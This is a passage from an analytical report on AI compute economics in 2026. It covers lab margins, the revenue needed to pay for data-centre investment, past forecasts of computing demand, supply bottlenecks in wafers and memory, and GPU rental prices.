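How much of that goes on compute depends on the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If compute is the only direct cost, a lab with a 40% margin spends 3.1 cents on the summary, and a lab with an 80% margin spends 1 cent. Heavy use can also make a subscriber unprofitable, which rarely happens to a software company. Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month requests 50 such summaries a day, which would cost $78 a month at list prices. The lab with the 80% margin spends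 about $16 on compute and keeps $4, whereas the lab with the 40% margin spends $47 and loses $27.

Both margins are realistic. Epoch AI's estimates of inference spending imply that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a gross margin of about 40% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, a margin of 85% (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the same figure. If Anthropic counted partners' fees as a direct cost, and partners still handled 47% of sales, the margin would be about 78%.

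Those are the margins of a good software company, but the rest of the accounts look quite different. Here is where each dollar of Anthropic's revenue went in the first half of 2026, if all its direct costs were compute:

| Use | Cents per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|
| Compute for serving customers | 15 |
| Other compute, mostly for research | 40 |
| Staff, marketing and everything else | 49 |
| **Total** | **104** |

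The extra four cents are the operating loss. A software company that cut its development budget could keep selling the same product for years, but a lab can't stop training for long. Gross margin alone therefore makes a lab look more like a software company than it is. Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion for the half-year, but that figure must include other research expenses, because it exceeds Anthropic's total compute bill of $8.9 billion.

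### Ten times the revenue on three times the compute

A lab's revenue and its compute bill can grow at very different rates. If serving customers costs nothing except compute, then

revenue = compute spending × share used for customers ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A lab that spends $10 billion on compute, uses 30% of that compute to serve customers and has a gross margin of 40% would have revenue of $5 billion ($10 billion × 0.3 ÷ 0.6). The table shows ways for that revenue to grow tenfold, and then tenfold again, while compute spending triples each time.

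| Case | Compute spending | Share used for customers | Gross margin | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 billion | 30% | 40% | $5 billion |
| Tenfold, with a higher margin | $30 billion | 30% | 82% | $50 billion |
| Tenfold, with a higher margin and share | $30 billion | 60% | 64% | $50 billion |
| A hundredfold, with a higher margin | $90 billion | 30% | 94.6% | $500 billion |
| A hundredfold, with a higher margin and share | $90 billion | 60% | 89.2% | $500 billion |

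Anthropic's recent growth resembles the first tenfold rise. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on compute and infrastructure was 4.3 times as high. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the cost of serving customers rose 2.4-fold while revenue rose 14-fold, which lifted the gross margin from about 12% to 85%. Anthropic could charge high prices for models that customers preferred, and it could get more answers out of each chip.

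A lab can't repeat this for long. Once its margin reaches 82%, doing it again requires a margin of nearly 95%, which would give any competitor with a similar model a reason to undercut it. If the margin and the customers' share stop rising, revenue and compute spending must grow at the same rate.

Anthropic's third quarter shows how quickly the relationship can turn:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
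|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute bill by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that half of the compute bill was for capacity rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under its long contracts. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan.

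A forecaster who assumed early in 2026 that Anthropic's compute would grow as fast as its revenue would have overestimated its compute threefold. It is now easier to underestimate compute, because a forecast that extends the past year's gap between revenue growth and compute growth would be too low once margins level off. Compute spending is also an imperfect measure of the amount of computing, since the price of compute has been rising.

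### Working backwards from the investment

AI revenue can also be compared with the revenue the industry needs. Suppose cloud companies invest $500 billion in AI data centres in one year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of a data centre's cost, so $400 billion would go to equipment and $100 billion to buildings and power supply. Suppose also that the equipment lasts five years and the buildings twenty, and that investors require a 10% return.

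An investment of I that lasts n years and must return r a year has to bring in I × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) every year, the same formula used for mortgage repayments. The equipment therefore has to bring in $106 billion a year, and the buildings $12 billion. Electricity, repairs and staff might add $20 billion. In total, the cloud companies need about $137 billion a year in rent from that one year's investment.

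AI labs then have to earn more than the rent, because they have other costs. Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar of compute in the third quarter and roughly broke even. If labs like Anthropic rented all the new capacity, their customers would have to pay about $236 billion a year. The result depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts:

| Equipment life | Required return | Rent needed per year | Customer revenue needed per year |
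|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | $193 billion | $331 billion |
| 5 years | 10% | $137 billion | $236 billion |
| 5 years | 15% | $155 billion | $267 billion |
| 7 years | 10% | $114 billion | $196 billion |

Shortening the equipment's life from five years to three raises the required revenue by 40%, while raising the required return from 10% to 15% raises it by only 13%. Investors who doubt the economics of AI therefore have more reason to worry about chips becoming obsolete than about the cost of capital. All four rows optimistically assume that customers use the capacity from the first day.

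If cloud companies spent $500 billion a year for five years, they would be running five years' worth of equipment at once, and customers would have to pay about $1.2 trillion a year.

Bain (2025) reached a higher figure by a different method. It estimated that meeting demand for computing in 2030 would take about $500 billion of investment a year. From the ratios of investment to revenue that cloud companies can sustain, it calculated that this would require $2 trillion of annual revenue. Bain also estimated that companies could use AI to save about 20% of their budgets for sales, marketing, customer support and research. Even if they reinvested all of those savings and moved their entire on-premises computing budgets to the cloud, the total would be $800 billion short of the $2 trillion.

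Bain's $2 trillion is probably too high for AI data centres. Bain assumes that each dollar of yearly investment requires four dollars of revenue, compared with about $2.40 in the calculation above. It took its ratios from the established cloud business, which has to pay for software development, sales teams and support for many thousands of customers. A company that leases a whole data centre to one lab needs much less of that. At a ratio of $2.40, the shortfall would disappear, because the required revenue would be no larger than the $1.2 trillion Bain had already found.

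OpenAI and Anthropic have since grown to $131 billion of annualized revenue, about 16% of Bain's $800 billion gap. To fill the whole gap by late 2030, their revenue would have to grow about sixfold in four years, or 57% a year. That is much slower than their recent growth, but the required rate is actually higher than 57%, because some of their revenue comes from budgets that Bain already counted.

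### Customers' money and investors' money

Cloud companies report rapidly growing AI revenue, but much of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't always pay with money they have earned. The growth therefore doesn't show that final customers are already paying for the data centres. In 2025 OpenAI had costs of $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its own customers, and investors covered the difference.

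Investors are still covering the gap between revenue and spending. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, as Forlini reports, and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at that rate. If investors became unwilling to add more, OpenAI would have to cut its spending on compute long before then, and cloud revenue would fall even if people used ChatGPT as much as ever.

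Anthropic is in a better position. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, so its customers were in effect paying its compute bills. It is less certain that they will cover its future bills. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for compute to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, so they have helped to finance their own customer.

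Anthropic's revenue has become less concentrated among its largest customers. Two customers each accounted for 12% of revenue in 2025, but none exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026, when the top five together accounted for about a quarter. Over the twelve months to September, 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each. They spent an average of about $2.2 million and made up 74% of revenue, while about 40 million smaller customers spent an average of about $230.

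Most of the growth came from existing customers. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, was about 900%. For a software company, 120% is a good result, because a customer who has bought a licence for every employee has little more to buy. An AI customer can keep giving its agents more work, but it can also cut that work back within a week.

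### Software budgets or wages

Forecasters who compare AI with software tend to see companies' technology budgets as the limit on AI revenue. Gartner put total software spending in 2025, including SaaS, at about $1.2 trillion. AI companies could win a large part of that, and perhaps expand it, but on this view they couldn't earn several times as much.

Others argue that AI companies sell work, so the relevant budget is employee pay, which totals perhaps $60 trillion a year worldwide. Renting an H100 for a year at $2 an hour costs about $17,500. If it could do the job of an engineer who costs $250,000 a year, an employer would save money even at 14 times that rent. Some employers already spend far more than an ordinary software budget. Uber's cap of $1,500 a month per employee is 75 times the price of a standard seat on Claude's Team plan.

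The choice of ceiling greatly affects compute forecasts. The table shows how much inference compute could rise in ten years at different levels of customer spending. It starts from $101 billion of inference spending in 2025 and assumes, as in the previous section, that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year.

| Customers' yearly spending on AI | Rise in compute at a 40% gross margin | Rise in compute at an 80% gross margin |
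|---|---|---|
| $0.4 trillion (a third of software budgets) | 70-fold | 23-fold |
| $1.2 trillion (all software budgets, or 2% of pay) | 200-fold | 70-fold |
| $3 trillion (5% of pay) | 500-fold | 170-fold |
| $6 trillion (10% of pay) | 1,000-fold | 340-fold |

If software budgets limit spending on AI, a thousandfold rise is impossible even if AI companies capture those budgets entirely. High margins also reduce the amount of computing that each dollar of revenue pays for.

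The weakness of the wage argument is that competition sets the price of AI work, and wages only limit how much that work is worth to an employer. Spreadsheets do calculations that once took rooms of clerks, but competition between programs keeps their price far below the clerks' wages. AI buyers have alternatives too. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's $600 million of price reductions came in a quarter when demand was still growing quickly. If engineering work became abundant, the value of an extra engineer might also fall.

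Surveys of adoption show plenty of room for growth but little sign yet that businesses are shifting spending from payrolls to AI. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. If every employee used it daily, the number of daily users would rise about sixfold, and any larger growth would have to come from heavier use.

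McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) is harder to reconcile with the view that companies will pay for AI out of wages. Only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. An employer can buy software because it promises convenience, but it can't keep paying for AI out of wages unless AI lowers its wage bill or raises its sales. The survey measures whether there is an effect, not its size, so it could miss large gains at the few thousand firms that supply most of the labs' revenue. Those firms have raised their AI spending too fast for software budgets to be a strict limit. For the typical company, spending even 2% of pay on AI would be a large change, and 2% of pay across the world economy would match what companies now spend on software.

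## How well have earlier forecasts of computing demand done?

Forecasts of AI computing made since 2023 have tended to be too low, but the most famous forecasts of the late 1990s, about internet traffic and computers' electricity needs, were far too high.

### Analysts kept expecting Nvidia to slow down

In 2025 stock analysts generally expected Nvidia to have sales of about $250 billion in 2027. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so this most likely meant the year ending in January 2027. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the second quarter of that year and $115.8 billion for the third. It forecast about $130 billion for the fourth, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Including the first quarter, revenue for the year will be roughly $420 billion if Nvidia meets its forecast, 68% above what analysts expected.

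If the analysts meant calendar 2027, their error will probably be larger. That year nearly matches Nvidia's fiscal 2028, when the company expects revenue to grow about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That growth would bring revenue to about $735 billion, almost three times the consensus.

Analysts knew how fast Nvidia had been growing but assumed that growth would soon slow. Revenue was $130.5 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. Reaching $250 billion two years later required growth of 38% a year, but revenue is on course to have grown by 79% a year. Analysts made a proportionally larger error over a much shorter period in May 2023, when they expected revenue of about $7 billion for the quarter that had just begun. Nvidia forecast $11 billion and then reported $13.5 billion.

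### A bullish scenario that tokens overtook

In *GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (BCG Henderson Institute, September 2024), Azhar, Candelon and colleagues asked whether generative AI could cause a lasting shortage of computing power. They deliberately assumed high inference demand and moderate supply, but still projected that inference would use only about 34% of the AI computing power in data centres by 2028.

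In this scenario, 30% of large businesses and 20% of smaller ones make substantial use of generative AI by 2028. Each employee at these firms starts by using 10,000 tokens a day, and from 2025 also has an agent that starts at 500,000 a day. Both amounts grow by 60% a year, the rate at which mobile data traffic grew between 2012 and 2022, so the agent uses about 2 million tokens a day by 2028. Models also grow, until an agent's model uses 3 trillion weights to process each token. The rest of the demand comes from government, personalised advertisements and consumers.

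Some of the assumptions behind the 34% can already be tested, although the figure itself can't be checked until 2028. In the paper's rounded figures, demand in 2028 is 1.4 to 2 × 10³⁰ operations a year. At two operations per weight, an agent's token takes 6 trillion operations, so that demand is roughly 7 to 11 billion tokens a second. The world was already processing an estimated 5 to 11.4 billion a second in mid-2026, so token use reached about the level of the bullish scenario two years early. But computation per token has been lower than the scenario assumes. Kimi K2.6 needs 64 billion operations per token, about 1% of the assumed figure. If inference does take 34% of supply in 2028, it will be mostly because these two errors happen to offset each other.

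Azhar and colleagues concluded that computing would probably remain affordable and widely available. This forecast has held up badly so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI noted that leaders at most major AI companies had said they wanted more chips than they could get. Azhar and colleagues compared inference with the whole supply of AI chips, which weakens their argument because training, recommender systems and spare capacity for peak hours also need chips. A shortage can therefore begin long before inference uses the whole supply. The paper did warn that electricity could run short even if chips did not.

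### Two forecasts that came close

In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast the world's stock of AI chips by multiplying two growth rates. It projected that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that production would grow 1.65-fold a year, limited mainly by high-speed memory and by the packaging that joins memory to the processor. Together, these rates give growth of about 2.25-fold a year.

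| End of year | AI 2027's forecast (H100-equivalents) | Estimate or current trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million operating |
| 2026 | 40 million | 53 million sold |
| 2027 | 100 million | 137 million sold |

The figures for 2026 and 2027 in the last column are extrapolations. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues, chip makers will sell 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. Even if quarterly sales stopped growing at the end of 2026, the stock would reach 99 million by the end of 2027, almost exactly the forecast.

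*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 large sites had 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, about 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a total of 44 million, compared with about 33 million on the trend above. But 44 million is probably too high, because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

AI 2027's accuracy for 2025 came partly from offsetting errors. It put the stock of computing power at 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and forecast that it would roughly double in 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that the stock started below 7 million and roughly tripled. AI 2027 also adjusts for the precision of the arithmetic, while Epoch AI counts only 8-bit operations, but Epoch AI says this choice rarely makes much difference. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips and quarters are typically uncertain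 by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so no one could have verified a closer match than AI 2027's forecast of 18 million.

AI 2027 predicted that the leading AI company's computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew 4.5-fold in 2025, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would reach $50 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. OpenAI reached that level, but Anthropic was already far above it. These results are little evidence for or against AI 2027's predictions of superintelligent AI, which rest on different assumptions.

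Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* used a simpler method to project capital expenditure. It extended a trend of 70% annual growth to project $770 billion in 2026 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Companies and analysts were expecting slower growth at the time. Epoch AI had projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the companies spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That was an easy test, since they had spent $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. The yearly total is a harder test, and Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts it at $777 billion. The close match may overstate the projection's accuracy, because Vanguard's series starts from a lower figure for 2025 and so shows growth of 87%, not 70%.

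Analysts still expect the growth to end soon. In the consensus forecast that Vanguard charts, spending reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then barely changes through 2030. Analysts predicted a slowdown too early for Nvidia, but this forecast could still be right, since spending can't grow by 70% a year for long.

### The internet that doubled every hundred days

In the late 1990s, executives at UUNET, the internet business of the telephone company WorldCom, claimed that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in a 1998 report. Doubling that often means growing 12.6-fold a year.

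Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T, compared the claim with what they could find out about actual traffic. Until 1995, much of the traffic in the United States ran over a government-funded backbone with full published counts. For later years, they estimated traffic from the capacity of commercial networks and evidence of how full the lines were. They found that traffic had roughly doubled each year in the 1990s, except in 1995 and 1996, when it grew about tenfold a year. The claim therefore described those two years fairly well, but the faster growth had already ended.

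Odlyzko estimates that US backbones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 and 20,000 to 35,000 at the end of 2000, a 13- to 23-fold rise. Doubling every hundred days would have produced a 25,000-fold rise, to 37 million terabytes a month. Split among the world's roughly 360 million internet users, that is over 300 kilobits a second per person, day and night. Anyone who had done this division in 1997 would have seen that the trend could not last, because most users had dial-up modems, which could carry only 56 kilobits a second.

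Telecoms companies raised money and laid fibre as if it would. Many of them planned to carry a large share of the same traffic. Equipment makers also found ways to send more and more colours of light down a single fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. After the crash, less than 5% of US long-distance fibre was estimated to be in use.

Even so, internet traffic grew at least 20,000-fold between 1990 and 2000, far more than the thousandfold rise that some now expect for inference. But the internet began the decade as a small network for researchers, and by the mid-2000s traffic growth had slowed to about 50% a year. Inference is already a large industry, so it has less room to grow that much.

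### The computers that would use half the grid

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in Forbes that the United States would have to burn more coal to power its computers. Mills had estimated that the internet used 8% of the country's electricity and that all computers and related equipment used 13%. Huber and Mills expected the digital economy to use half of the grid's output within about ten years.

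Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimates against measurements of real equipment. Huber and Mills had assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times what the equipment used. Koomey found that Mills had overestimated the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. In a fuller count, the Berkeley group estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2% of US electricity, or 3% including telecoms equipment and electronics manufacturing.

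The forecast of rapid growth was wrong too. Koomey estimated that data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010. In a 2020 paper in Science, Eric Masanet, Koomey and others estimated that the amount of computing in the world's data centres rose 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. Electricity use per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year as operators replaced old servers, ran several jobs on each machine and moved work into efficient large data centres.

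Those gains kept electricity use flat only for a time. The Berkeley laboratory later estimated that data centres' share of US electricity use rose from 1.9% in 2018 to 4.4% in 2023, as companies installed AI chips that use a lot of power. A forecaster who had concluded from the 1999 episode that efficiency gains always offset growth would not have predicted this rise.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

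The internet forecast failed because people treated a spurt as a trend. AI had a similar spurt in 2023, when the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would have risen 216-fold over the next three years. Growth has since been 2.5-fold a year, which compounds to 16-fold over three years, so a forecast that assumed the 2023 rate would now be too high by a factor of 14. Forecasts based on today's token counts could make the same mistake, since some of the fastest growth rates come from only a few months of data.

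Huber and Mills overestimated the electricity needed for each task, and Azhar and colleagues assumed that computation per token would keep rising. Both multiplied activity by a fixed or growing amount of electricity or computation. Efficiency gains can make such a forecast far too high even when activity grows faster than expected. They can also make the same forecast too high in one unit and too low in another. Over the year that Li measured, a forecast of threefold growth in capacity would have been too high if capacity was measured in 8-bit operations and too low if it was measured in agents' requests.

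Orders can exaggerate demand during a shortage. A customer who needs 100 routers may order 100 from each of three suppliers, keep the first to arrive and cancel the rest, so the three receive orders for 300 in total. Many buyers of network equipment did this in 2000. Cisco, the largest maker, bought parts to meet the orders, and in 2001 it wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory. AI forecasters can also count the same money more than once if they add up the sales of labs, cloud companies and chip makers.

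Analysts made the opposite error with Nvidia, predicting a slowdown even though chip buyers had already announced much of their spending. Growth usually does slow after a company doubles its sales, and an analyst who is too optimistic may look foolish. AI 2027 and Epoch AI did better over one or two years because they started from production plans and recent spending, which change slowly. That method is much weaker beyond the period companies have planned for, and no forecast of AI computing has yet been tested over ten years.

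### How investors lose money on a correct forecast

ASX (2026), the operator of Australia's stock exchange, describes Global Crossing, which was founded in 1997 to connect the world with fibre-optic cable. Its founders were right that the internet would need the cable, but the company went bankrupt in 2002 and its shareholders lost everything. Amazon and eBay later profited from networks that others had paid for.

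Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a cable, $8 billion of it borrowed at 8% interest. It expects to sell 100 units of capacity for $20 million a year each, and demand matches the forecast. But rivals have built cables too, and competition cuts the price by 90%. The company sells all 100 units for $200 million a year and spends $100 million of that running the cable, so it can't pay its $640 million of interest. A new owner who buys the cable out of bankruptcy for $500 million earns 20% a year from the same customers. Global Crossing listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

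Late demand can hurt investors as much as competition can, especially if they own AI chips. Fibre can last for decades, so late demand still benefits whoever owns the cable by then. Suppose an investor needs a 10% annual return and buys equipment that earns nothing for the first two years. Equipment that lasts 20 years must then earn 26% more in each remaining year than it would have needed to without the delay, while equipment that lasts five years, as AI chips might, must earn 84% more.

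Investors can also lose by paying too much for a company that succeeds. Cisco survived the crash, and its yearly revenue tripled from $18.9 billion in 2000 to $56.7 billion in 2025. But its share price did not pass its March 2000 peak until December 2025, because buyers in 2000 had paid for even more growth.

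## Can supply keep up, and what do rental prices show?

Growth of about threefold a year in AI computing is roughly the product of three factors:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (wafers taken from other products) ≈ 3

A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips. Better chip designs get more computation out of each wafer, and new factories process more wafers. The largest factor in the growth of AI compute supply is that Nvidia and other AI chip designers are buying wafers that would otherwise have become processors for phones and PCs.

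That factor must eventually stop growing, because AI's share of the wafers can't exceed 100%. AI designers' share of the output of N3, one of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes, is on course to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027, which would give them 1.43 times as many wafers. Taking all of N3's output would raise that to 1.67 times, still less than one year's growth at 1.8. They can also buy wafers from TSMC's older and newer processes, but that would probably delay the limit by only a year or two.

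The table shows how much yearly production of computing power would then rise in ten years:

| Assumption | Growth a year | Rise in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three factors continue | 3.0-fold | 64,000-fold |
| AI takes the rest of N3, then grows only through better chips and new factories | 1.68-fold, plus 1.67 once | 300-fold |
| The same, but factory output grows by 35% a year instead of 20% | 1.89-fold, plus 1.67 once | About 1,000-fold |
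| AI takes the rest of N3, and factory output stops growing | 1.4-fold, plus 1.67 once | 50-fold |

A thousandfold rise therefore needs advanced factories to produce about 20 times as many wafers in ten years, compared with six times on the current path. If labs also raised the share of their chips used for inference from a third to 90%, a 300-fold rise in total computing would allow an 800-fold rise in inference.

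The three factors are rough estimates. AI 2027 assumed a similar gain from better chips but slower production growth, at 1.65-fold a year compared with 2.16-fold here. The main uncertainty is how many wafers will be available for AI chips.

### What takes longest to build

Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto wafers, is the slowest bottleneck to relieve. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML depends on specialised suppliers of mirrors and lasers, who can't expand quickly either. The supply of EUV machines will probably limit new factories until at least 2030. If so, computing capacity can't keep growing threefold a year once AI has taken most of the available wafers. That would rule out the 200,000-fold rise that Epoch AI's current trend would produce over ten years. A thousandfold rise by the mid-2030s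 would still be possible, because ASML and its suppliers would have several years after 2030 to catch up.

A chip factory takes two or three years to build in Taiwan and often longer elsewhere. Factories already under construction therefore largely determine output through 2028, whatever customers are willing to pay. Forecasts that growth in computing will accelerate in the next two years are very unlikely to come true.

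High-bandwidth memory takes about as long, since memory makers also need new factories. They can convert existing lines sooner, but high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so converting lines creates shortages of ordinary memory. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their levels a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects. A long shortage would push the cost of a thousandfold rise well above $3.5 trillion a year.

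Getting a grid connection can take longer than building a chip factory, but operators can avoid the wait by generating their own power, usually with gas turbines. Over ten years, the amount of power matters more than the wait. The 48,000 Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 draw about 6 gigawatts, at roughly 130 kilowatts each. A thousandfold rise in computing would need about 35 times as much spending and, if watts per dollar stay flat, 35 times as much power. Those racks' share alone would rise to about 220 gigawatts, more than two-fifths of average US electricity use, and the racks made up only 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. The same calculation for the high case of 180,000-fold gives more than ten times the electricity the world generates.

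Construction is the quickest to speed up. A new data centre usually takes one or two years, but Elon Musk's AI company fitted out its first site, in an old factory in Memphis, in about four months. Local opposition can add delays, and it became an issue in the US elections of November 2026. Construction delays could easily make a forecast for 2027 wrong, but they matter much less for one that runs to 2036.

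### How rents rose in 2026

If demand outgrows supply, the rental price of compute should rise. Customers can rent chips by the hour, for a year or for five years. Providers of on-demand chips post an hourly price and seldom change it, so in a shortage, chips sell out before the price rises. AI labs usually sign for four or five years. SemiAnalysis considers the price of one-year contracts the most sensitive measure, because smaller customers use these contracts and larger ones turn to them when they run short of compute.

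The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. The firm surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month, takes the middle half of the prices they report and checks the result against actual transactions. By March, half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for an order of 64 chips, and some customers were dividing up their clusters to sublet them.

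A second index from the same firm did not show the rise. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* explains that the index combines an hourly price from each provider, gives hyperscalers extra weight and rejects implausible jumps. For the H100, it also blends in survey data. Its H100 price was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, so anyone watching only this index would have seen no sign of a shortage.

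Spot prices, which are for chips rented at short notice, were lowest in February. By about the middle of the year they were more than 40% higher, and the price of Nvidia's newer B200 had risen much faster. An index from Ornn, based on completed transactions, put the B200 at $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 six weeks later. The B200's price peaked at nearly $10 on November 8. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) is a reposted news report that gives Ornn's prices after that peak. The highs in this table are calculated from the percentage falls in that report. The last column is from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name its index.

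| Chip | Autumn high | About November 23 | November 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | – | – | $2.95 |
| H200 | $7.77 (November 11) | $6.53 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $9.95 (November 8) | $9.07 | $9.52 |
| B300 | $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | $10.85 |

The indices show that the B200 became more expensive, but by different amounts. Silicon Data, another price tracker, found that the B200's spot price rose by only 28% between May and November, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, while Ornn's figure almost doubled between mid-April and late November. The different starting dates may explain some of the gap, but the two companies probably also cover different sellers. Price measures differ even for the H100, the most widely traded chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that a transaction index was $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while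 the median advertised price was $3.53, based on just 36 listings.

Rental prices also suggest that memory is scarcer than processing power. An H200 has the same processor as an H100 but 76% more memory, and its memory is 43% faster. In late November it cost 2.3 times as much to rent. Inference on large models needs a lot of fast memory, so we would expect this price gap if inference were driving up rents. A forecaster who counts H100-equivalents would treat the two chips as identical.

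### The fall in November

SpaceX, which merged with Musk's AI company and rents out many of its chips, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Large customers were already paying about that much, so the cut removed the premium that small customers had paid during the shortage. Musk replied that SpaceX's average price was still rising. He said that only deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters cost more, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026).

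Other sellers were also looking for customers. In The Information, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who think some AI startups rented too much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, suggests that US restrictions on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may free up chips for American labs. That would lower rents in the short term without any change in worldwide demand for computing.

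SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX. At SpaceX's current asking price of $5 an hour each, those chips would bring in about $180 million a month. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, so the H200s would be only about 6% of the bill. Anthropic may be replacing old chips with newer ones. Cancelling the main contract would be a more serious sign of weaker demand. Anthropic can do that on 90 days' notice after early 2027, and its executives told analysts in November that the arrangement would not last beyond the middle of that year. Musk disputes this and says Anthropic wants more.

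### What Google pays SpaceX

Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 chips, a mix of GB200s and GB300s. That is $8,182 per chip a month, or $11.21 per chip-hour at about 730 hours a month. 凤凰网 reports a payment of $920 million, which would be $11.46 per chip-hour.

When the terms became known, this was roughly twice the spot price. Google had good reasons to pay more, because a lab or cloud company needs thousands of chips in one place, security for its models and customers' data, and confidence that the chips will still be available next month. Spot rentals offer little of this. Tight connections between chips matter too. SpaceX had trouble linking its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

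By November 28, spot prices had risen nearly to the $11.21 Google pays, which was only 18% above the price of a B200 and 3% above that of a B300. These chips are similar to the ones Google rents, though they usually come in smaller, less tightly connected systems. Google's contract runs until June 2029, so it will pay well below market rates if rents keep rising and well above them if rents return to early 2026 levels.

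### What a forward price would reveal

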